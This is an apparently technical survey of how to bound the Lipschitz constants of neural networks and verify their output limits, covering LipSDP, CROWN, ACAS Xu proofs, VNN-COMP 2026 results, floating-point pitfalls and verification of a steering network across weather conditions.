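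Having few inputs helps if there is only one hidden layer. With two inputs, such as speed and altitude, the kinks of 100 neurons are 100 straight lines, which cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, few enough for a computer to check them all. With ten inputs there can be about 19 trillion pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm avoids this kind of growth with the number of inputs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that the exact problem stays hard even for convex networks, although finding their lowest output is easy.

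Computing L is also hard for deep networks with a single input. The layer ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1) folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. Twenty such layers need only 40 neurons but create more than a million linear pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses deep one-input networks to prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within about 5% of L. Under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can approximate L within any fixed factor for three-layer networks with many inputs, because even deciding whether L is zero is hard.

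These theorems concern worst-case networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. A guaranteed upper bound is always available, but it is hard to guarantee that the bound is close to the true value.

### The product of layer norms

If one layer lengthens any difference between inputs by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, together they lengthen it by at most 6. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore an upper bound on L. ReLU has a constant of 1, so it doesn't change the product. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, has a constant of one quarter, as Luo and colleagues point out, although Scaman and Virmaux listed it as 1. Both values give valid bounds, but using one quarter makes the bound 262,144 times smaller in a network with nine sigmoid layers.

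For Euclidean distance, a matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a list of numbers. Software usually estimates this by power iteration. It starts with a random list, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the list towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and another by 2, a start midway between the axes gives estimates of 2.55, 2.86 and 2.97, which approach 3 from below. If the software stops early, it understates the norm, and the product of the layers' constants may no longer be an upper bound. An engineer who needs a proof has to add an allowance for the error or use a larger norm with an exact formula, such as the square root of the sum of all the squared weights.

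Scaman and Virmaux measured how far the product can exceed the true constant. They trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough for a grid search to come close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search found 6.6; with ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17.1. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million, but nobody knew how far that was from the true constant.

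The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which seldom happens. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke et al., 2025) proves that for wide networks with random weights and no biases, L grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the depth. By that formula, going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies L by 1.8, while the layer product grows by a factor of about 11,600. The proof requires the width to grow with the sixth power of the depth, and training changes the weights, so the contrast is only suggestive for real networks.

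### Ten blocks that do nothing

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x. At x = 3 the two terms are 3 and 0, and at x = −3 they are 0 and 3. The slope of f is 1 everywhere, so L = 1. The first layer of this network maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by a factor of √2. After the ReLU, the second layer subtracts one number from the other, which can stretch distances by another factor of √2. The layer product is therefore 2. Ten such blocks in a row still return x, so L is still 1, but the layer product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

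The factor of 2 is the slope a block would have if both neurons were on, since its output would be x − (−x) = 2x. Without biases, no input turns both on. If each neuron has a bias of 0.001, both are on for inputs between −0.001 and 0.001, and the slope there is 2. Ten of these blocks have a true slope of 1,024 over an interval about 0.000004 wide, even though their output never differs from x by more than 0.01.

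The two chains differ only in their biases, so any method that ignores biases and gives a valid upper bound must return at least 1,024 for both. The example also shows that a change to the network with no noticeable effect on its outputs can multiply L by a thousand.

### Tighter bounds from the same weights

Some tighter bounds take little extra computation. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example under the sum distance. Its hidden neurons compute ReLU(4x − y) and ReLU(−x + y), and the output is the first plus twice the second. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives 5 × 2 = 10. The output gives the first neuron half the weight of the second, and using the same relative weights in the first layer's bound lowers the total to 6. Treating ReLU as half a straight line plus half an absolute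 value lowers it to 4. This bound is exact, because at x = 1 and y = 0 only the first neuron is on, and the slope in x is 4.

Badings and colleagues needed such bounds to prove that controllers reach a target without entering unsafe states. They check a condition at grid points and use L to extend the result to the surrounding cells, so a bound 2.5 times smaller allows cells 2.5 times wider in every direction.

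Scaman and Virmaux's improvement, SeqLip, searches for the worst on-off pattern between each pair of neighbouring layers. It cut the ten-layer bound from 19,248 to 2,463. Trying every pattern gives an upper bound but is practical only up to about 20 neurons per layer. For larger layers they use a greedy search, which can miss the worst pattern, so the result is only an estimate.

### Semidefinite programming

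Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which considers all the layers together. Compare any two inputs to the network. If a neuron's input differs between them by u and its output by v, then for a ReLU v lies between 0 and u, so v(u − v) is never negative. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λ of zero or more and looks for the smallest ρ such that

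(output change)² + 2 × the sum of all λv(u − v) ≤ ρ × (input change)²

whatever values the v's take. The sum is never negative in the real network, so the inequality still holds without it, and √ρ is an upper bound on L for Euclidean distance. Finding the best ρ and λ's is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist.

The original paper also proposed a variant with terms that couple pairs of neurons. It called this variant the most accurate, but the variant does not give a guaranteed bound. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −2 to −1. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. The coupling terms require the difference between the output changes to lie between zero and the difference between the input changes. Here the output changes differ by 1 and the input changes differ by 0, so the requirement fails.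 *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) cites counterexamples from Pauli and colleagues and keeps only the separate multipliers. The variants with one λ per neuron or one per layer remain valid.

The norm of the product of all the weight matrices can exceed L, although Fazlyab and colleagues call it a lower bound on L. For the ten blocks, the norm is 1,024 and L is 1. The norm is the steepness the network would have with every neuron on, and suitable biases can turn them all on. LipSDP ignores the biases, so its bound can never be below this norm. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that LipSDP is nearly exact because its bound comes close to the norm, but this does not show that the bound is close to L.

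With one λ per neuron, LipSDP took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in 12 minutes, but they did it by splitting the network into five-layer sections and multiplying the sections' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying bounds layer by layer.

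Recent work has mostly tried to remove this size limit. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) compares the main successors. ECLipsE works through the network in stages and gets bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while ECLipsE-Fast is faster but gives looser bounds. EP-LipSDP, the tightest of the three, restates the problem in terms of eigenvalues and keeps LipSDP's best bound. All of them would still return a bound of at least 1,024 for the ten blocks.

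### Using the biases and the region

A bound for a limited region can take the biases into account. FastLip, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, first calculates a range for every neuron's input over the region. These ranges show that some neurons are always on and others always off. FastLip then works backward through the layers to calculate a range for each slope, letting only the remaining neurons switch on or off. The largest slopes in those ranges give an upper bound on how steep the network can be in the region.

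For the ten blocks with x between 0.1 and 0.4, every neuron is decided and the bound is exactly 1. With x between −0.1 and 0.4, both neurons in each block are undecided and the bound goes back to 1,024. Splitting this region at zero gives a bound of 1 on each part. The larger of the two bounds holds for the whole region, because the average slope along a straight line crossing both parts is no greater than the steepest slope on that line. Splitting takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows, since ten intervals per input make 100 boxes for two inputs and ten billion for ten.

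*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) combines this idea with semidefinite programming by giving each neuron its own range of possible slopes within the region. Its strict upper bounds are much tighter than global ones and approach the exact Jacobian as the region shrinks. It is the most promising recent method for networks too large for exact search, because an operating domain is always a limited region.

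Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP finds the maximum size of the gradient in a region exactly by solving a mixed-integer program. The program represents each neuron's state as a variable that must be 0 or 1, with constraints that tie these variables to an actual input in the region. The solver can rule out groups of combinations of neuron states without trying each one, but it can still take exponential time. If it stops early, it returns a valid upper bound. A variant called LipLP allows the variables to be fractions, which gives a looser upper bound in less time.

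Even LipMIP can return 1,024 for the original ten blocks, because at x = 0 every neuron's input is zero, and the program may count such a neuron as on or off. The answer is still an upper bound, but it may not be exact, since the proof of exactness covers only networks in general position and these blocks don't meet that condition.

### Sampling and CLEVER

The easiest method is to compute the gradient at many random inputs and keep the largest. Apart from errors at kinks, this gives a lower bound on L, since the steepest point may lie elsewhere. If a network is steep only across a region 0.0001 Mach wide in a domain 0.4 Mach wide, 5,000 random samples have a 29% chance of missing that region. Ordinary gradient-based optimisation does not help with ReLU networks, because the steepness is constant on each linear piece and so gives the search no direction.

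CLEVER, also from Weng and colleagues in 2018, tries to account for larger gradients that the sampling missed. It records the largest gradient in each batch of samples and fits a distribution from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is its estimate of L. The fit depends on the gradients that the sampling found, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that some networks have tiny gradients at nearly all inputs and still change sharply between them, so CLEVER greatly overestimates their robustness.

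### Measured accuracy and running time

Jordan and Dimakis compared these methods on two kinds of small network. One classified handwritten digits as 1s or 7s, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The other used synthetic data, with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons. Errors are relative to the exact constant.

| Method | Result | Digits: time, error | Synthetic: time, error |
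|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Lower bound | 0.33 s, −42% | 0.30 s, −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 21 s, −37% | 1.8 s, +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 69 s, 0% | 39 s, 0% |
| LipLP | Upper bound | 0.23 s, +39% | 0.03 s, +362% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | 0.002 s, +63% | 0.001 s, +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 21 s, +114% | 2.7 s, +39% |
| SeqLip | Estimate | 0.02 s, +120% | 0.02 s, +99% |
| Layer product | Upper bound | under 0.001 s, +213% | under 0.001 s, +997% |

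CLEVER's estimate was too low on one network and too high on the other. The size of the input region probably explains much of the change in ranking among the upper bounds. Bounds for the digit networks had to cover only pixel changes of up to 0.1, while those for the synthetic networks had to cover the whole range of every input. The smaller region favours LipLP and FastLip because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout it. LipSDP was also at a disadvantage on the digits because it gives a global Euclidean bound, and converting that to the maximum distance over 784 inputs multiplies it by √784 = 28.

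Nazarov and colleagues repeated the digit comparison in 2025 with networks of other sizes. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, LipMIP computed a constant of 350 in 6 seconds, and LipSDP computed a bound of 480 in 12 seconds. Sampling 150,000 points also took 12 seconds but reached only 277. Their adaptive sampling, which concentrates on parts of the domain where the gradients are large or variable, reached 290 in 45 seconds. LipMIP, the exact method, was the fastest and most accurate here, which makes it a good first choice for small networks.

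That advantage disappears as networks get deeper. With five hidden layers of 8 neurons, LipMIP reached its 300-second limit with only an upper bound of 520. LipSDP gave an upper bound of 429 in 11 seconds, and sampling found a lower bound of 94. Nazarov and colleagues say LipSDP's bound is at least 356% too high, but they calculated this from the sampled lower bound. Since the true constant may be well above 94, LipSDP's bound is at most 356% too high. They also acknowledge that no current method, including their own, can handle networks close to the size of large commercial models.

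### Attention layers

All these methods rely on each layer having a finite Lipschitz constant. Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved in a 2021 paper that ordinary dot-product attention does not have one over all possible inputs. An attention layer takes a list of inputs, multiplies them in pairs to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns weighted averages of the inputs.

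Take three inputs that are single numbers, x, a and −a, and leave out the trained matrices. The layer's output for x is

(x·e^(x²) + a·e^(ax) − a·e^(−ax)) / (e^(x²) + e^(ax) + e^(−ax)).

At x = 0, the slope of this formula in x is (1 + 2a²)/3. That is 1 when a = 1, 67 when a = 10, and 6,667 when a = 100, so no upper bound holds for every a. The slope grows because a appears twice, once in the score that x affects and once in the value that the layer averages. Softmax, which converts scores to weights, does not cause this growth, since its Lipschitz constant is one half.

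If all the inputs stay between −10 and 10, the slope of an attention layer has a finite maximum, because the slope is continuous and a continuous function on a bounded region that includes its edges always has one. The layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant over a bounded operating domain, although it can be large. For a layer deep inside a network, the engineer first has to prove bounds on the values that reach it.

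### Which numbers belong in a proof

To prove that a network stays below its ceiling, an engineer needs an upper bound on the network's steepness. This can come from a layer product with its norms rounded up, LipSDP with separate multipliers, FastLip, or LipMIP, even if LipMIP is stopped early. The bound must cover the whole operating domain, plus any allowance for noisy readings beyond its edge, and use the same distance measure as the requirement. Solvers also round their arithmetic, so the engineer should put LipSDP's ρ and λ values back into the inequality and check separately that it holds, with a margin for rounding.

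Sampled gradients, however many there are, can only warn that a network may be too steep. If one exceeds the ceiling, the engineer should run the network on two nearby inputs and divide the size of the change in output by the distance between the inputs. A ratio that exceeds the ceiling by more than rounding can explain proves that the network fails. CLEVER and greedy SeqLip cannot prove a pass or a failure, but they can suggest which of several networks to examine first.

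For the digit network with five hidden layers, L is between 94 and 429. The network passes if the ceiling on L is 500 and fails if the ceiling is 90. If the ceiling is 200, these bounds don't show whether the network passes, and the engineer has to split the domain, let the exact search run longer, or train a flatter network.

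## Proving output limits over a range of inputs

Often an engineer only needs the output to stay within stated limits for every input in a stated set. A program can try to prove this directly, so the engineer does not always need to know L. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write such a requirement as "if x belongs to D_in, then f(x) belongs to D_out". For a runway camera, D_in could be every image in which each pixel is within 0.01 of its value in a particular photograph, and D_out could be every list of scores in which "occupied" has the highest score.

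A test checks one input in D_in, while a verifier must cover every input in it, usually infinitely many. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard terms. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, so an unsound one may approve a bad network. It is complete if it can prove everything that is true, so an incomplete one may reject a good network.

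The Lipschitz constant L gives a coarse proof of output limits over a region of inputs. If the output is 50 at the centre of the region and no input is more than r from the centre, the output stays within 50 ± L × r. This range assumes that the output changes at its maximum rate all the way from the centre to the edge. Bound propagation usually gives a tighter range. It passes the whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to compute a range that contains every possible output.

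### Interval propagation

The simplest version keeps a lowest and a highest value for every neuron. To get the highest value of a weighted sum, it uses the highest value of each input that has a positive weight and the lowest value of each input that has a negative weight. If a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, then 3a − 2b + 1 lies between −3 and 4. ReLU never decreases, so the method applies it to both ends of the interval. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

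The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its output ranges from 0 to 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Interval propagation gives a looser range. Both x and −x range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. An output of 2 would require x = 1 and −x = 1 at the same time, but the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. Interval propagation therefore cannot prove that the output is at most 1.5, even though the network meets that limit.

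Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the output lies between 0 and 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the output has the same bounds. Combining the two halves gives the exact output range, [0, 1].

Interval propagation can also give a tight output range when Lipschitz bounds are very loose. For the ten blocks that each compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), every method that ignores biases returned a Lipschitz bound of at least 1,024, while interval propagation returns the exact output range, −1 to 1. With the added biases of 0.001, it returns −1.01 to 1.01, even though that version has a slope of 1,024 near zero. A proved output range, like a fixed tolerance, does not limit how steep the network is inside the region.

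### Linear relaxation

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps track of how neurons depend on the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If both have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is undecided, and

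αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN starts at the output and works backward, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight. It ends with one linear formula in the inputs that is never below the output and another that is never above it. The maximum or minimum of a linear formula over a box is easy to find.

For f, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. They add up to 1, because the x's cancel, so CROWN proves an upper limit of 1 without any splitting. A harder example is g(x) = |x| − |x − 0.5|, which takes four ReLU neurons and has a true range of −0.5 to 0.5:

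| Method, for x between −1 and 1 | Range proved for f | Range proved for g |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| Intervals, split at zero | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to 1 |
| CROWN | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| CROWN with the best slopes | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| CROWN with the best slopes, split at zero | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

CROWN usually sets α to 1 if the neuron's range reaches at least as far above zero as below it, and to 0 otherwise. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradients to search for better slopes. For g, this narrows the output range by a third, but no choice of slopes gives bounds tighter than ±1. The two lines leave a triangle of possible values around each undecided neuron, and shrinking it requires splitting the problem or adding constraints that link several neurons.

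CROWN needs l and u for every neuron to draw the lines, so it must bound the earlier layers first. Ducoffe (2024) compares this backward method with a forward one in *Robustness Verification*, a set of slides on work at Airbus. The forward method carries linear formulas from the inputs to the outputs. It needs no preliminary bounds, but it is less accurate and does not scale to large images. The backward method has difficulty with networks that have large outputs, such as image generators.

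### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to show whether the network meets the requirement, branch and bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately. It sets aside the parts proven to meet the requirement and splits the others again. Most tools also search for an input that breaks the requirement, since one such input is enough to show that it fails. The process ends with a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout.

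A verifier can split the range of an input, as in the table, or split a neuron into the case where it is on and the case where it is off. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, because the number of boxes multiplies with each additional one. In a ReLU network, splitting neurons makes the method complete in principle, because every neuron is linear in each final case, but the number of cases can double with every undecided neuron. β-CROWN, another refinement, uses the on-or-off assumption when computing bounds, so each split also tightens the bounds elsewhere in the network.

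In a small region, most neurons are either on for every input or off for every input, so the network is nearly linear and the first bound may be enough. As the region grows, more neurons are on for some inputs and off for others, the lines bounding each of these neurons move further apart, and the verifier has to split more often.

### Around a point or over a whole region

Most published proofs cover a small region around one sample point. Ducoffe describes an efficient way to produce them for the loads-to-stress networks, which have 216 inputs and only 165 hidden neurons. An attack first searches for a violation, CROWN then tries to prove stability where the attack found nothing, and an exact mixed-integer solver checks the points that are still undecided. The attack found every unstable test point, so the two slower methods were needed only to prove that the other points were stable.

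A thousand such proofs establish little about the rest of the domain. If each one covered a tenth of the range of every input, together they would cover at most one part in 10²¹³ of a 216-input box. With two inputs, a verifier can work through the whole takeoff domain, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 0 to 15,000 ft, because boxes 0.02 Mach wide and 100 ft high divide it into only 3,000 pieces.

A complete set of boxes does not show that a network meets EASA's stability objective if each proof compares inputs only with the centre of their own box, because two nearby readings can fall in neighbouring boxes. A more direct approach is to analyse two copies of the network together and prove that f(x + d) − f(x) stays within the tolerance for every x in the domain and every allowed perturbation d. This doubles the number of input variables but covers every such pair of inputs. Until 2026, the field's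 standard file format, VNN-LIB, could not express a property that applies the same network more than once, but version 2.0 can, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known proofs over parameter ranges concern ACAS Xu, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. It repeatedly gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original design looked up the advisories in tables that took more than 2 GB, too much for older avionics. A proposed replacement uses 45 neural networks that take about 3 MB, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

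Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how two further quantities determine which network is used: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and a time variable τ, which has nine. The network gives each advisory a score, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

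Guy Katz and colleagues published the first proofs in 2017 with a solver called Reluplex. Their ten properties all have the form of the implication above, which *UR4NNV* (2024) describes as requiring an input in a specific region to produce an output in a given safe region. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when an intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. The proof covers ranges of distance, angle and speed that an engineer can read off directly, and it doesn't depend on a sample point.

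By contrast, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applied Reluplex to regions around particular inputs. It proved 125 regions safe against every wrong advisory and another 52 safe against specific ones. In one region, the advisory stays "clear of conflict" for every input within 0.28 of (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). This guarantee is hard to relate to an operating requirement, and nothing ensures that the 177 regions cover the domain.

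Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. In the original work, the solver took from seconds to days per question and never finished some of them. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. SuperSimple, a tool that uses an attack and CROWN but never splits the problem into smaller ones, proved only 54. Splitting therefore accounts for most of the proofs, even in networks with only 300 neurons.

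The ten properties cover only parts of the input space, and none of them limits how steep the scores are. A proof about one network also doesn't cover the change in output when the system switches to another of the 45. A larger gap is that most of this work ignores the aircraft's motion. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that the system is meant to prevent collisions, which depends on a long series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. They analysed the whole loop and found the early prototype unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory and an intruder that flies straight. A similar kind of analysis can also prove safety, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did for two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS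 X.

### What verifiers can handle now

The annual competition best shows what current tools can do. In July 2026, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 problems in its main track on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above. It solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

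Selected results for α,β-CROWN show how uneven that capacity is:

| Problem | Network inputs | Trained constants | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
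| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The first row matters most for an operating domain because its requirement covers the whole region and the feedback loop together. Its networks combine a controller, the physics of the system it controls and a function that marks certain states as safe. The verifier has to show, for every state within stated limits, that the marked states satisfy the safety constraint and that the system never leaves those states. These networks are tiny, with at most six inputs and a few thousand constants, and half of the 12 violated the requirement.

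Network size alone explains little in the other rows. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many constants as the transformers, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. In the robustness problems for aircraft parts, only 2 to 16 of the inputs vary. The transformers' problems let every pixel change by up to 1/255, and attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems and left out those that plain CROWN could already solve, so the shares in those two rows are lower than the tool would achieve on ordinary test images.

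Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result is hard to accept at face value. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and gave 10 wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. A tool that answered "proved" for every transformer problem would also have scored full marks. Ladner and colleagues note that these problems contain few known counterexamples and so may not expose an unsound verifier.

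Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take too long to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to check six such image classifiers on 10,000 test images each. It ran out of time on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network.

Verifiers also contain bugs. Across the main track, the organisers attributed 94 wrong or unsupported answers to NeuralSAT and one to α,β-CROWN. An applicant should therefore check important results with a second tool. It would be better if verifiers output proofs that a small, separate program could check, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

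### When the deployed network differs from the proved one

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after nearly every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the 32-bit format keeps. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which a graphics processor may change from one run to the next.

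Rounding can break a property that a function has mathematically. In real arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. But Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, so a proof that the real-number function is monotonic does not apply to the program.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for three image classifiers with ordinary training. A formally verified tool had certified that no input within a certain radius of a test image would change the label, and Murray searched for counterexamples. The search found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, and at radii up to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. It found none for any test image at the radii researchers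 normally use for these classifiers, from 0.141 to 0.3.

Tampering with a network's weights can make its certificates false. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large intermediate values produce larger rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were demonstrably false at the normal radius. For the colour-photograph classifier, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were demonstrably false. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the arithmetic precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested approved networks that misbehaved when deployed.

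An aviation applicant controls its own weights, so sabotage of this kind is less of a concern than accidental harm from converting to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The natural precaution is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the requirement and show that rounding error cannot exceed the difference. Murray's method does this by bounding the gap between the floating-point and exact outputs over the whole region. Most of the networks lost few certificates under this method.

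Verifying the program code itself would close the gap completely, but the tools are far from ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 constants. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11%, the wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

### A steering network between clear and foggy images

Cameras have thousands of inputs, and weather changes most of them at once. A box around a clear image that is large enough to contain the same scene at night also contains a vast number of images that no camera could produce. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoid this by reducing the weather to one number. They render the same view in clear and in degraded conditions, and define a blend

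x(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image), for s between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has a single input, s, however many pixels the image has.

They tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a highway loop and an arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one small steering network on clear images only and another on a mixture of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. The car drove at a constant 20 mph and could drift at most 2.19 ft from the lane's centre before part of it left the lane.

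Ghalan and colleagues turned that distance into a steering limit by calculating the constant steering error that would use up the 2.19 ft in 1.85 seconds. This limit is 1.2% of full steering, or about 0.84 degrees. They chose 1.85 seconds to fit the point where cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and used the same value for the arterial. The verifier averages the change in steering along the lap, relative to the same network's steering on clear images, and divides that average by the limit to get a relative bias. The network passes if the bias stays between −1 and 1. They had first used the worst single image instead of the average, but that rejected networks that drove well.

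At each position, or pose, along the route, they split the range of s into 16 sub-intervals, ran plain CROWN on each and kept the worst result. With only four sub-intervals, one bound exceeded the limit by 7%. Optimising the slopes took much longer and barely improved the bounds, since there was only one input.

The arterial had 133 poses, and the proof allows a different strength at each. With ten strengths per pose, 1,330 runs of the network would find the worst combination, because the bias is an average of separate terms and the worst combination uses the worst strength at each pose. Ghalan and colleagues point out that there would be 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive or sample, but this comparison overstates the method's advantage. The 2,128 bounds that CROWN computes for each condition are valuable because they also cover every strength between the ten.

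Next, they compared the verdicts with simulated laps. The distances in this table are the largest drift from the lane's centre:

| Training | Condition | Highway | Arterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | 1.32 ft, certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Clear only | Night | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
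| Mixed | Fog | 0.37 ft, certified | 1.95 ft, not certified |
| Mixed | Night | 0.85 ft, certified | 1.00 ft, not certified |
| Mixed | Low sun | 0.54 ft, certified | 2.19 ft, certified |

The verdicts match the driving in all six highway cases, though the researchers also set the time constant on that road. On the arterial they match in four of six, and the two mismatches can be explained. The mixed-trained network stays within the limit in fog and at night if the strength is the same everywhere. It exceeds the limit, at 1.18 and −1.21, only if the strength changes from pose to pose in the most damaging way, which did not happen on any lap. The certified case is more worrying, because the car used its entire 2.19 ft allowance in low sun but drifted only 1.00 ft in the uncertified night case. The bias measures how much the weather changes the steering, but not how well the network steered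 to begin with.

For the clear-trained network on the arterial, the bias peaked below full strength in both fog and low sun. In fog it was 1.01 at a strength of 0.41 and 0.69 at full strength. In low sun it was 1.87 at a strength of 0.60 and 0.37 at full strength. Both cases would have passed a check of only the fully degraded images. On the highway, no single strength was worse than full strength.

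Ghalan and colleagues connect these peaks to the fact that the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions: "The failure was between the test cases the whole time." But the laps were driven at full strength, where the calculated bias was well within the limit, so a peak at 0.41 or 0.60 cannot by itself explain the failure at 1. The criterion would have passed a network that fails at full strength, which counts against the criterion. The average may hide the problem, since a long error to the left in one bend cancels an error to the right in another. A car that has begun to drift also sees the road from positions that the captured images do not include. Even in clear weather, the same network's bias was already 1.37 ft.

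The blended images may also not resemble real weather. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so an image 41% of the way from clear to foggy is not what a camera would record in thinner fog. At night the simulator switches on the headlights, and a blend shows them at partial brightness under a half-dark sky. Ghalan and colleagues had rejected a standard mathematical model of fog because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog, although the images looked similar. The same could be true of the blends. Rendering fog at intermediate densities and driving through it would test both the images and the predicted failures, but Ghalan and colleagues leave closed-loop tests of those failures to future work.

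## Testing stability across the whole operating domain

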